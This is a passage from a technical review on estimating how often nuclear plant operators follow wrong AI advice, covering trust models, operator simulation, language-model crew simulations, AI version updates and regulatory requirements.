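| Rancor | 78 of 8,307 (0.94%) | 54 of 8,368 (0.65%) | 1.5 |
| Compact Nuclear Simulator | 86 of 9,048 (0.95%) | 28 of 9,360 (0.30%) | 3.2 |

An analyst converting student error rates into operator error rates would therefore need a different factor for each simulator. Error rates can also be higher on a simple simulator than on a full-scope one. Licensed operators failed 15 of 43 tasks that required continuous adjustment on Rancor (35%), while crews in HuREX failed 29 of 556 such tasks in full-scope simulators (5%). Rancor also cannot provide data on diagnosis, which many AI aids are meant to support.

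None of these factors applies to *f*. Operators know more than students and can spot more bad advice, but they may also have years of experience with equipment that is rarely wrong. Researchers would have to give both groups the same wrong advice to find the conversion factor.

In a SHEEP experiment, participants started up the Rancor reactor with either automatic or manual control of the rods that regulate its power. Park and colleagues report that automation made errors 2.65 times as likely overall and 4.12 times as likely for students. Both results were significant only at the lenient 90% confidence level. The figure for licensed operators was 1.68, which was not statistically significant.

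The size of this effect is uncertain because Park and colleagues call the figures logistic regression coefficients. Such a coefficient is normally the logarithm of an odds ratio, so 2.65 would mean that the odds of an error were about 14 times as high. However the figure is read, it is not a value for *f*, because the automation gave no advice. Many students stopped watching the core temperature while the automatic control was raising the power.

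### The NRC's own experiments

The NRC has run a similar programme, the Human Performance Test Facility, since 2012. It tests novices and formerly licensed operators on common control room tasks. A research team member with an operator's background plays the senior operator, which keeps the scenario similar for every participant. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues name dependence and errors of commission as key gaps in the data for HRA, and expect the programme's methods to help fill them. Levine also lists the treatment of commission errors among the weaknesses of current HRA. Both gaps are relevant to AI advice, because an operator who follows a wrong recommendation may commit an error that depends on the AI's error.

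In two experiments with automated emergency procedures, Watkins and colleagues compared automation that acts only after the operator consents with automation that acts unless the operator objects. The second, more automated version sped up responses on some tasks, but it did not consistently lower workload and sometimes raised it. Participants' ratings of trust did not differ significantly between the two versions, but their general attitude to automation, measured beforehand, predicted how they used it. A study of *f* should therefore also measure this attitude, because a sample of unusually trusting volunteers could give a misleading rate.

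The same set-up could measure dependence if the researchers planted wrong recommendations and ran a control group without them. IDHEAS-DATA cannot yet replace such an experiment because its dependence table has columns for the type of dependence, a description of the event and the source, but none for error rates.

### Asking experts

Expert panels can provide a number within days. For the NRC's 2017 method, six specialists estimated the probability that a crew in an emergency dismisses critical data after misunderstanding the situation. Their estimate was 0.25, within the 0.15 to 0.65 range found in most experiments on *f*.

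The agreement may be a coincidence. Xing and colleagues explain that the panel assumed crews would diagnose correctly from their procedures if they had the right information. This assumption fails under automation bias, because the crew has the right information on the gauges but does not use it.

Experts can also overlook the condition that matters most. Fourteen teams of analysts studied the feedwater scenario with the stuck level indicators, using the crews' procedures. Most did not identify the masked information as a main cause of failure and predicted much lower error probabilities than the seven failures in ten would suggest. A panel that has never seen crews use a particular AI could easily make the same mistake.

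### Logs without the right answer

An AI aid can automatically record which recommendations operators accept. This gives a plant records of thousands of real decisions at almost no cost, but the log does not include which recommendations were right.

In the earlier event tree, 5% of the advice was wrong, and operators followed 98% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice. Their log would show 94.6% acceptance. It would show the same figure for operators who could not tell good advice from bad and accepted 94.6% of each, but those operators would fail 9.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for the first group.

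To tell correct advice from wrong advice, reviewers have to establish the right answer for a random sample of decisions. If 5% of the advice is wrong, they would need to review about 1,600 decisions to find 80 with wrong advice. Reviewing only the rejected recommendations would be quicker, but it would miss every case in which the operator followed a wrong one. In a control room, unlike in breast screening, people may never find out that a recommendation was wrong if it caused no trouble.

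### Combining general studies with a few operator trials

Bayesian updating lets an analyst start with an estimate from other people and tasks, called a prior, and correct it with a small number of relevant trials. Kim and colleagues describe a simple version for SACADA:

Updated probability = (prior probability × prior weight + number of failures) ÷ (prior weight + number of trials)

The prior weight is the number of trials the analyst considers the earlier evidence to be worth. Suppose the analyst sets *f* at 0.35 with a weight of 10. In the usual statistical model (a beta distribution), this gives a 95% range of about 0.10 to 0.65, close to the range from most of the experiments. The plant then runs 20 simulator trials in which the AI gives wrong advice, and operators follow it in four. The updated value is (0.35 × 10 + 4) ÷ (10 + 20) = 0.25, with a range of about 0.11 to 0.42.

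If 5% of the advice is wrong and operators wrongly override 2% of the correct advice, the total failure probability is between about 0.025 and 0.040. This range is precise enough for many purposes, and HRA estimates often differ by much more than that between analysts. A better estimate of the advice error rate for the particular accident would probably improve the result more than another 20 trials.

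The choice of prior weight matters most when there are few trials. With a weight of 100, the same 20 trials would lower *f* only to 0.325. That weight would be hard to justify, because the earlier experiments involved different people and aids. A very small weight, such as the 0.001 that Kim and colleagues mention, is also risky because it makes the result depend almost entirely on the data. With that weight and a prior of 0.01, the 12 faultless diagnoses in HuREX would give an updated error probability below one in a million, whereas Park and colleagues' estimate from the same 12 trials is 0.0385.

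Updating also cannot remove a bias in the trials. If the 20 trials came from sessions in which 40% of the advice was wrong, the 0.25 is based on operators who had good reason to distrust the advice. Operators using the plant's real aid may never have that reason.

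## Can simulation capture trust that changes with experience?

Operators who have just seen an AI make an error will probably check its next recommendation more carefully than operators who have seen fifty correct ones in a row. A fixed human error probability (HEP) gives both groups the same probability *f* of following wrong advice. It also leaves out how the response to one recommendation changes the plant, which affects the time and evidence available for judging the next. A simulation can represent both effects, but only if it includes a rule for how experience changes trust.

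### Simulating the operator and the plant together

In dynamic HRA, a computer runs a virtual operator against a model of the plant many times and counts the failures. Boring, Lew and colleagues (2024), in *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER 3.0) User Guide*, describe the version from Idaho National Laboratory. HUNTER has three modules: the plant simulator, the procedures, and an "individual" module for PSFs such as stress and experience. A scheduler keeps them on the same clock, and each cycle runs roughly as follows:

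1. The simulator moves the plant forward and updates its readings.
2. The virtual operator looks up the readings that the current procedure step asks for.
3. The software draws a time for the step from a distribution and uses an error probability to decide whether the operator performs it correctly. The PSFs adjust these values.
4. The operator's action changes the plant, and the next cycle begins.

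This loop can produce effects that an analyst using a worksheet would have to foresee. For example, if the operator is slow, more alarms go off, and the added stress slows the operator further.

In one test, the virtual operator tried to start up a simplified plant 500 times and succeeded 404 times. It made 10 errors in 8,078 actions and 20 errors in 23,824 indicator checks. At least 66 of the 96 unfinished runs therefore contained neither kind of error, and an analyst who only added up those two error rates would have missed most of the failures.

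*A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025), which presents a rival method, objects that HUNTER merely compares times and depends on experts to rate the PSFs. The first objection is overstated, because HUNTER also has an error probability for each basic activity. The second is fair, because an analyst has to choose whether a PSF is a fixed multiplier, switches on after a particular event or changes continuously with the plant (Ulrich, Boring and colleagues, *Rancor-HUNTER*, 2025).

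The older Information, Decision and Action in Crew context (IDAC) model goes into more psychological detail. Chang and Mosleh (2007), in *Cognitive modeling and dynamic probabilistic simulation of operating crew response*, define fifty factors in eleven groups and specify how they affect one another. When alarms sound, the virtual operator first judges how serious the situation is and how much time is left. If the time left seems short for the task, the operator feels more time pressure. This raises stress, which can narrow attention or make the operator cling to a first explanation. The operator's actions then change the plant and produce new information.

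IDAC leaves out learning during an accident because its scenarios last a few hours at most. It mentions decision aids among the resources operators may think they have for solving the problem, but how good an aid seems is not the same as how often it has been right.

### Equations for trust

Psychologists have had equations for changing trust since the 1990s. In the best-known early experiment, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant and rate their trust in it from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give the resulting model, which can be written as:

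T(t) = φ₁T(t − 1) + A₁[P(t) + φ₂P(t − 1)] + A₂[F(t) + φ₃F(t − 1)] + a(t)

Here T is trust in trial *t*, P is the plant's performance, F records whether a fault occurred, and a(t) is random variation. The other symbols are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. Because trust depends on its own previous value, a single fault can lower it for several trials.

Lee's thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, added operators' confidence in their own manual control to the model. With each person's general preference for manual or automatic control also included, the model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of three automatic controllers. The fit is good, but it applies to this plant and to controllers that act by themselves. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the equation does not carry over directly to other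 tasks because it needs measurements of performance and faults.

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, started from decision field theory, which describes how people deliberate. Attention moves back and forth between possible outcomes, and a preference builds up until it crosses a threshold. Gao and Lee linked successive decisions, so that the result of each decision changes the person's beliefs about the automation before the next one. These beliefs affect trust and self-confidence, which determine the preference for automatic or manual control. Because the preference has to cross a threshold, trust can fall for some time before behaviour changes.

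A stripped-down version of their update, without self-confidence or random variation, is:

New trust = old trust + s × (outcome − old trust)

The outcome is 1 if the advice proves right and 0 if it proves wrong, and *s* is the weight of the latest experience. Suppose trust starts at 0.5 and *s* is 0.2. The simulation also needs a rule that turns trust into behaviour. For illustration, let *f* rise linearly from 0.15 at zero trust to 0.65 at full trust, which covers the range from most experiments, and let the wrong override rate fall from 10% to zero.

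| Experience so far | Trust | Probability of following the next wrong advice | Probability of overriding the next correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.050 |
| 1 correct recommendation | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.040 |
| 2 correct | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.032 |
| 3 correct | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.026 |
| 4 correct | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.020 |
| 5 correct | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.016 |
| 5 correct, then an error the operator discovers | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.033 |
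| 5 correct, then an error the operator never discovers | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.013 |

After five correct recommendations, the operator is considerably more likely to follow the next wrong one. But if 5% of the advice is wrong, the overall failure probability falls from about 0.068 to 0.044, because the operator rejects less correct advice. In an accident where the AI is wrong half the time, the same experience raises the failure probability from about 0.23 to 0.29.

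The last row shows a problem specific to advice. Gao and Lee distinguish automation whose performance people can always observe from automation they can judge only while using it. With a diagnostic aid, operators may follow wrong advice and never learn that it was wrong, so the error counts as a success for the aid. With a small *s*, trust would also stay high for a while if the advice got worse.

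The equation could help correct the bias in experiments that plant many errors. If operators learn every outcome, their average trust eventually equals the share of advice that is right. In a long simulator session with 40% wrong advice, trust would average 0.60 and *f* would be 0.45. For a real aid that is wrong 1% of the time, *f* would be nearly 0.65. An analyst could convert one figure into the other, but only after someone had measured *s* and the relation between trust and behaviour for real operators.

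### Does one error matter after a hundred successes?

A Bayesian model of trust can produce a very different trust value from the same history. Suppose the operator treats the AI's record as evidence about a fixed accuracy and starts as if they had already seen one right and one wrong recommendation. Trust is then the number of right recommendations plus 1, divided by the total plus 2. After 100 correct recommendations, trust is 101/102, or 0.99. A single error then lowers it to 0.98, whereas in the equation above it would fall from almost 1 to 0.80.

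The choice between the two equations matters most for very reliable aids, whose errors are rare. After an error, the Bayesian operator hardly becomes more careful, while the other operator is noticeably warier for several decisions. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also cite evidence that trust falls more when automation fails at an easy task than at a hard one. Neither equation represents this effect.

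In a hidden-state model, the analyst assumes the operator is in one of a few states, such as "checking" or "accepting", and infers the state from behaviour. The analyst therefore doesn't have to interrupt operators to ask how much they trust the aid. Researchers have applied related methods to other aspects of operator performance. Abbas and colleagues used a hidden Markov model to predict failure in a simulated chemical plant, and *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) tracks nuclear operators' situation awareness over time. To model trust, an analyst would have to include the AI's past errors among the causes of a change of state.

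### Joining a trust equation to HUNTER or IDAC

HUNTER's individual module is the obvious place to model trust. The analyst would add the AI alongside the plant simulator as a source of advice, with an error rate that depends on the plant's condition. In each cycle, the virtual operator would receive a recommendation and follow or reject it with a probability based on current trust. If the plant's response showed whether the advice was right, the software would update trust before the next recommendation. The analyst would also have to add steps for checking and rejecting advice, because HUNTER's virtual operator follows written procedures.

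HUNTER's developers use "lag" to describe the delay before a PSF such as stress affects performance, and "linger" to describe its continued effect on later tasks. Trust that recovers slowly after an error is a kind of linger, so simulating it would mainly require adding a variable to the software.

In IDAC, trust could connect to two existing factors: the operator's confidence that the situation is on track, and whether the plant responds as expected. IDAC's bias factor also includes the influence of a recognised authority, and some operators may see an AI as one.

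Operators mostly build up trust over months of routine work and may get only a few recommendations during an accident, so IDAC's lack of learning is less of an obstacle than it seems. An analyst could run the trust equation over the aid's operating history and use the final value as the starting trust in the accident simulation. This would provide most of the benefit of modeling how trust changes.

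Nobody appears to have published such a combination. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) looks for the factors that make people in nuclear plants work well with AI. Several of the researchers work at the laboratory that developed HUNTER, but their study is separate from the HUNTER research.

### Crews played by language models

*TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the equations with conversations between language-model agents. The agents played the crews in two nuclear accidents. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the crew misunderstood the state of the reactor for about 138 minutes. At Chernobyl in 1986, the crew continued a dangerous test until the reactor exploded.

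Three agents, all running on the model DeepSeek-V3.2, played named members of each crew. Their instructions covered knowledge, duties, rank and behaviour under stress, including how readily they would defer to a superior. In each round, the software reported events at the plant from the historical timeline, and the agents spoke in order of rank. Another agent then read the whole conversation and scored it on five measures, such as the delay before anyone identified the right response and the share of procedural decisions that were wrong.

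A run passed if it met every criterion for its accident. For Three Mile Island, for example, the delay had to be between 100 and 170 minutes and the share of wrong procedural decisions between 25% and 50%.

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 30 | 20 |
| Runs with a complete set of scores | 23 | 19 |
| Passed | 10 (43.5%) | 10 (52.6%) |
| Passed, as a share of all runs | 33% | 50% |

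The average delay in the successful Three Mile Island runs was 134.8 minutes. After each round, a hidden moderator agent checked whether the agents were behaving like the historical crew and privately corrected them if they were not. In trials without the moderator, agents consistently found the right diagnosis or began to recover too early. Xiao and colleagues consider the average delay strong evidence for the method, but because the moderator partly determined it, it is weak evidence that the simulation could predict the delay in a new accident.

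The same applies to the finding that crew members' doubts went unheard in every run. The moderator corrected junior agents who challenged their superiors more than the historical record allowed.

Xiao and colleagues reply that real operators also work under norms and social pressures that do not appear in the record of what they said, and that the moderator stands in for these. This is a reasonable aim, but in a new accident nobody would know which behaviour the moderator should enforce. They also argue that the pass rates understate how well the method works, because every failed run missed on only one measure, the share of procedural decisions that were wrong. Scores on this measure ranged from 0 to 100% even when the conversations were otherwise similar. If the scoring is that unreliable, some of the passes may also be due to luck.

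The model was also probably trained on accounts of both accidents, which investigators' reports, books and articles describe in detail. The agents even had the real operators' names. The model could therefore reproduce the crew's mistakes from memory without being able to predict those of another crew. It could also use hindsight to reach the right diagnosis too soon, which may be one reason the moderator had to intervene. A match with history is therefore weak evidence of how the simulated crew would handle an unfamiliar accident.

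Xiao and colleagues list four limitations: unstable scoring, the use of a single model, the division of time into rounds, and runs lost to incomplete scores. They do not list exposure to accident reports, but they plan to test other models and less fully documented events, which would partly address it. Unpublished simulator exercises would be a better test, with the results kept from both the model and the moderator. Some of these exercises would need an AI aid that gives wrong advice, since neither historical crew had one.

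### An AI agent limited by the operator's estimated state

The other 2026 proposal, from the same group, uses HRA during operation. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent helps operators through procedures on a digital control room's screens, and a running estimate of the operator's error probability limits what the agent may do.

One component works out which screens and controls a procedure requires. A second simulates the operator with ACT-R, a long-established computer model of memory, attention and movement, to estimate how long the task will take and, from that, Pt, the probability of running out of time. A third uses a language model and the IDHEAS-ECA factors to estimate Pc, the probability of failing despite having enough time. A "safety gate" combines Pt and Pc. If the risk is low, the agent may help with minor tasks such as moving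 between screens. If the risk is high, the agent may only make suggestions, and the operator has to approve any action.

The gate prevents the agent from acting alone when the operator is overloaded, but the same operator must then judge the agent's suggestion. An overloaded operator may judge it badly, as people under time pressure did in Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles. NuHF-Claw has no variable for trust, so it treats an operator who checks each suggestion the same as one who approves them all. Requiring approval from a less busy colleague might be safer.

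A trust variable could be added through ACT-R. Morita, Miwa and colleagues used ACT-R in *Modeling Decision Making on the Use of Automation* to simulate people who switch between manual and automatic control while tracing a moving line.

Xiao and colleagues recruited only three graduate students to test NuHF-Claw, although their results mention six participants. The students worked through reactor shutdown procedures on a simulator, and the predicted times closely matched the recorded cursor movements. The test did not include wrong advice, so it cannot show whether the gate prevents operators from following such advice. Estimating Pc can take up to 150 seconds, and a fast-moving accident may have changed by then. They plan to reduce the delay with smaller local models and to improve the estimate of the operator's state with eye tracking and brain measurements.

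### More parameters need more data

The worked trust example has five adjustable values: the starting trust, the two ends of the range for *f*, the highest wrong override rate, and *s*. A fixed event tree needs only *f* and the wrong override rate to describe how operators respond to advice. Researchers would need about 130 crews who receive wrong advice at the start and another 130 who receive it after five correct recommendations to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in *f* from 0.40 to 0.57. Measuring *s* precisely, or finding out whether it differs between crews, would take many more crews.

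HUNTER's developers, Ulrich and colleagues, accept that data are the main constraint. They say that virtual operators need more data before they can generalise, and have connected HUNTER to the Rancor simulator partly to collect it. New users can learn Rancor in 30 minutes and complete a scenario in 5 to 10, while the software records their actions. This makes hundreds of trials practical, but short sessions cannot reproduce trust that operators have built up over a year.

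Boring, Ulrich and colleagues also set a modest goal for simulation in *Virtual Human in the Loop (VHITL)* (2025). They report that HUNTER reproduces human performance well in a variety of scenarios, but they are still studying whether this extends to new ones. They would use virtual operators to screen thousands of situations, then test the troublesome ones on people, which they call the gold standard. A trust model could already help with this screening. An analyst could run the same accident with low, medium and high starting trust to see which recommendations would do the most damage if operators followed them.

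A trust model should pass a stricter test before analysts use it to estimate an HEP for a PRA. Researchers could fit it to one group of crews, predict when a second group will follow wrong advice, and compare its predictions with those from a single fixed *f*. If the trust model does no better, the fixed value is preferable because it needs less data and is easier to check.

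## What happens to the estimate when the AI changes?

Whether an analyst uses a fixed value of *f* or a trust model, the data come from one AI system, one kind of plant and one group of operators. The resulting HEP is valid only while these stay roughly the same, and an AI aid can change much faster than a control panel.

### Four kinds of change

The table shows which terms in the earlier formula for advised work each change affects: the advice error rate *a*, the probability *f* of following wrong advice, the probability *e* of failing after rejecting it, or the probability *w* of a wrong override.

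| Change | Term that moves first | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| The plant or the patients drift away from the training data | *a* rises | *e* rises if the new cases are also hard for people |
| The supplier updates the model | *a* changes, by different amounts for different cases | *f* and *w* reflect habits that no longer fit |
| The system learns in use | *a* keeps changing | *f* and *w* lag behind |
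| The operators adapt | *f* and *w* change | *e* and the unaided HEP rise if skills fade |

Learning in use is the hardest of these changes for an analyst to handle. Skogstad and colleagues point out that an AI system has to learn and change to reach its full capability, which makes any analysis of it "quickly outdated". A system that learns from operators' decisions could also pick up their mistakes. If it treats each accepted recommendation as correct, it becomes more likely to repeat wrong advice each time operators follow it, so a high *f* raises *a*.

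Operators' behaviour can change even if the AI does not. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate three effects. The immediate effect is the effect of advice on a first-time user. The habituation effect is the difference between a long-time user and a first-time user. The skilling effect is the difference between someone who has just lost the aid and someone who never had it. Habituation changes *f* and *w*, while a loss of skill raises the unaided HEP and probably *e*. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed examined changes in behaviour over time, so most published results mix early and late use.

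Some evidence suggests that skills can fade quickly. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), people judged whether information was true, with and without a chatbot. Their unaided accuracy after using the chatbot declined steadily over four weeks. This is a reason to measure operators' unaided performance again after a plant introduces an aid, but it can't be used to estimate how fast their skills would fade, because trained operators practise far more than these participants did.

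### A decline that nobody announces

Operators get no notice when drift makes an aid worse. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, reanalysed an experiment on how much worse an aid has to get before people report it. Sixty participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was right 75% or 90% of the time. After a training phase of at least 60 trials, they completed another 100, in which the aid's reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. They checked each output and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought the aid had become less reliable. Each participant completed 12 such scenarios.

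The fitted model gives these probabilities that a typical participant had pressed the button:

| Actual loss | Started at 75%, after 80 trials | Started at 75%, after 100 | Started at 90%, after 80 trials | Started at 90%, after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 31% | 6% | 9% |
| 5 points | 56% | 68% | 43% | 55% |
| 10 points | 85% | 91% | 89% | 94% |

Participants were slower to report a small decline in the better aid. After 80 trials, the loss they had an even chance of reporting was 5.6 points for the better aid and 4.1 points for the weaker one. By interpolation, they had an even chance of reporting a 5-point loss after about 91 trials with the better aid and 72 with the weaker one. A 10-point loss took about 40 trials with either.

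However, participants with the weaker aid also reported many declines that had not happened. After 100 trials, a 5-point loss raised the probability of a report by 37 percentage points with the weaker aid and by 46 with the better one. Participants who started with the better aid were therefore more reluctant to report a decline, but no worse at telling a real decline from chance variation. This fits the original analysis of the experiment, in which these participants reported declines more slowly but more accurately.

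These participants knew that a decline was possible, and it was their job to look for it. Operators with other work to do will probably take longer to notice one. In *CRiDiT* (2026), a test of trust in AI systems, users' trust did not change after 16 of 25 declines in the system, and this held for both experts and non-experts.

A delay in noticing the change causes extra errors, which are easy to estimate. Suppose the advice error rate rises from 5% to 10%, operators follow 30% of wrong advice, and nobody notices for 80 decisions. The aid gives 80 × 0.05 = 4 more wrong recommendations than before, and operators follow 4 × 0.30 = 1.2 of them. If operators also wrongly override 2% of correct advice, the HEP rises from 0.034 to 0.048. That is only just below the unaided HEP of 0.05 in the earlier example, so the aid has lost almost all of its benefit.

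Better attention would not fully solve the problem, because 80 decisions are too few to detect this decline reliably. Someone who always knew the right answer and raised the alarm at eight wrong recommendations would catch the decline only 55% of the time, and would raise a false alarm in about 5% of periods with no decline.

Operators who do notice may also overcorrect. If they halve *f* to 0.15 but start rejecting 5% of correct advice, the HEP is 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.06, which is higher than before they noticed or without the aid. Adjustment can be slow too. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed a chess study in which the AI's advice suddenly got worse. The players' performance fell sharply and had only partly recovered when the observations ended, ten trials after the change.

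### Why a better version can make the team worse

An update can lower the average error rate of an AI's advice and still cause more accidents. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust its predictions for elderly patients and no longer checks them. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients.

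The same thing could happen in a control room. Suppose, for illustration, that operators follow 80% of an aid's wrong advice about leaks because it has rarely been wrong about them, but follow only 20% of its wrong diagnoses of sensor faults because they check those.

| Fault | Share of cases | *f* | Old version wrong | New version wrong | Failures from wrong advice, old | Failures from wrong advice, new |
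|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 20% | 0.8 | 1% | 10% | 0.0016 | 0.0160 |
| Sensor fault | 80% | 0.2 | 6% | 2% | 0.0096 | 0.0032 |
| All cases | 100% | – | 5.0% | 3.6% | 0.0112 | 0.0192 |

The new version gives wrong advice less often, but operators follow wrong advice 70% more often overall. An analyst who multiplied the new error rate by the old average *f* of 0.0112 ÷ 0.05, or 0.22, would wrongly predict that failures fall to 0.008. If operators learn to check leak diagnoses as carefully as the others, failures fall to 0.0072, below the old level, so the harm lasts until they have learned to do this.

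Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of an AI update on online workers who labelled objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Workers could instead have the correct answer computed, for no reward. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting everything earned nothing on average, and workers made money only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Workers did better if the update introduced no new errors, but if it introduced some, they did worse than workers who got no update.

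The size of this effect does not carry over to a plant. Marvin's users could not judge the objects on their own, while trained operators can often make their own judgments. But Marvin's users learned the result of every decision, and operators may not find out for months that the aid now fails on leaks.

Bansal and colleagues defined an AI update's compatibility score as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They trained simple models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set made every model more accurate, but the compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. Penalising new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy.

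Later researchers found the same pattern in language models. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports that, on some tasks, updates turned more than 60% of right answers into wrong ones. The losses were larger when the update improved overall performance only slightly. Adding a component trained for compatibility reduced these losses while keeping most of the improvement.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined updates of small open models. When Qwen 3 replaced Qwen 2.5, accuracy on a multiple-choice test rose by 2.1 percentage points, but the new version failed on 365 (29%) of the 1,245 questions that the old version had answered correctly. Some of those earlier answers were probably lucky guesses, since the old version got fewer than half of the questions right. On school mathematics problems, the old version was right about nine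 times in ten, and the new version failed on only 2.6% of the problems that the old version had solved. Those failures still made up more than a third of the new version's errors, and users have the least reason to expect them.

Operators may also fail to benefit from a real improvement. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people did a detection task with aids of different reliability and used the more reliable aids less efficiently. If an update cuts the advice error rate from 5% to 1% but operators still reject 2% of correct advice, wrong overrides cause 87% of the remaining failures. The analyst then needs to improve the estimate of *w* more than the estimate of *f*.

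### Keeping the estimate valid

A plant can prevent updates and learning in use by freezing the version it has tested. If the assistant searches documents, the plant also has to freeze the search software and the document collection. *RAGFlip* (2026) compared an older search method with three newer ones on 6,484 questions for which the old method had found a relevant passage. Each new method missed the relevant passages for about 2% of these questions. The language model had already answered most of that 2% wrongly, so at most 0.5% of all the answers changed from right to wrong. The loss is small, but a record that named only the language model would not show it. Freezing also keeps known faults in service and does nothing about drift or changes in the operators.

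Keeping the old version as a fallback has limited value because someone has to know when to use it. Sheng and Lu sent the 10% of questions with the highest apparent risk back to the old model, but this clearly improved accuracy in only one of three tests because the old model also got some of those questions wrong.

Giving the aid the same test cases every week reveals an update or the effects of learning, but not drift, because the test cases do not change with the plant. To detect drift, reviewers have to monitor the advice error rate by establishing the right answer for recent decisions, which takes time. They need about 150 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and about 800 for a rise from 1% to 2%. Software can give an earlier warning by flagging readings outside the range of the training data, although unusual readings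 do not always lead to wrong advice.

Analysts can use the event tree to choose the advice error rate that triggers a new analysis. Suppose the risk model allows an HEP of up to 0.04. With *f* at 0.30 and *w* at 0.02, the HEP reaches 0.04 when the advice error rate is (0.04 − 0.02) ÷ (0.30 − 0.02), or about 7%. If *f* is really 0.65, the HEP reaches 0.04 at an error rate of about 3%, so an aid that is wrong 5% of the time is already over the limit. A plant that has not measured *f* should therefore assume a high value for it when setting the trigger.

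Not every trigger requires a completely new HRA. After drift, the analyst may need only a new advice error rate and a check on whether the new cases are also harder for people. After an update, the plant can first run the new version silently, recording its advice without showing it to operators, as Wang and Baiocchi describe for trials. The silent run gives the advice error rate for each type of fault and a list of cases that only the new version gets wrong. It cannot give *f*, because operators don't see the advice.

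A short test with operators can fill that gap. Liu proposes measuring people's accuracy on the same cases before and after they see wrong advice, which is enough to calculate *f*. Liu also wants testers to report how much people gain from correct advice, because someone who rejects all advice would otherwise look resilient.

The list of newly wrong cases is also the best material for retraining operators. A simulator session in which the new version misdiagnoses a leak might help them decide when to check its advice, whereas being told that it is 98% accurate does not. But each measurement of *f* takes about 80 trials with wrong advice, so a plant that received a new version every month could not finish testing and retraining before the next one arrived.

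An HEP for advised work should therefore come with a range, a named version and the conditions under which it holds. If the advice error rate is between 3% and 7%, *f* is between 0.15 and 0.65, and *w* is 0.02, the HEP is between 0.024 and 0.064. An analyst could enter this range in the PRA for one accident type, one version of the model, search software and documents, and crews who have used the aid for at least six months. The range does not cover the next version, even if the supplier describes the update as minor, because Marvin's users did worse due to the new errors, not the average accuracy.

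## Do regulators require numbers for human performance when AI advises?

No regulator in nuclear power, aviation or medicine appears to require a human error probability (HEP) specifically for people who act on AI advice. A regulator can instead demand a test showing that users perform adequately, or a general assurance that a person oversees the AI. Few organisations will calculate an HEP for advised work unless a regulator asks, because it takes many trials to produce and may stop being valid when the AI changes.

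| Rules | HEP | Test with users | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear | Part of the PRA, where a licence decision uses one | Simulator validation of new control rooms | Licensed operators, with no separate AI duty |
| European aviation | None | Evaluations with pilots | Proposed objectives for human-AI teaming |
| US medical devices | None | Validation test for critical tasks | No general duty |
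| European medical devices | None | Usability evaluation | Through the EU AI Act |
| EU AI Act | None | No set test of oversight | Article 14 |

### Human error in a US nuclear licence

In US nuclear licensing, human error probabilities (HEPs) appear in the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Applicants for most new designs must describe a PRA and its results, and owners of existing plants submit PRA results when they use risk to justify a change. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judges such a change mainly by how much it raises the frequency of core damage and of a large early release of radioactivity. Operator errors contribute to both frequencies, so reviewers may question the HEPs, but the NRC does not prescribe a human reliability analysis method or a maximum HEP.

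The NRC reviews control room design separately, using the guide NUREG-0711. According to Stein, designers are expected under this guide to justify each decision to automate a function, assess the monitoring this leaves to operators, and show that operators can take over when the automation fails. The last major step is integrated system validation, in which crews work through normal and abnormal scenarios in a simulator. Morrow and Hughes Green (2026) write in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants* that this validation should show that workload, task performance and critical actions stay within acceptable limits.

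This test produces a pass or a fail, and a pass by only a few crews is weak evidence of a low HEP. If the AI gave only correct advice during the test, the result also gives no information about *f*, the probability of following wrong advice. Planting wrong advice in some scenarios would provide that information.

The NRC's new rule for advanced reactors, Part 53, requires designs to reflect "state-of-the-art human factors principles" wherever people support safety functions, but it sets no error rate for those people. Morrow and Hughes Green, who work on human factors at the NRC, explain that reviewers adjust the depth of their review to a design's novelty and to how much safety depends on people. A plant that needs its operators to control an accident would therefore get more scrutiny than one that does not.

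### Adding an aid to an existing plant

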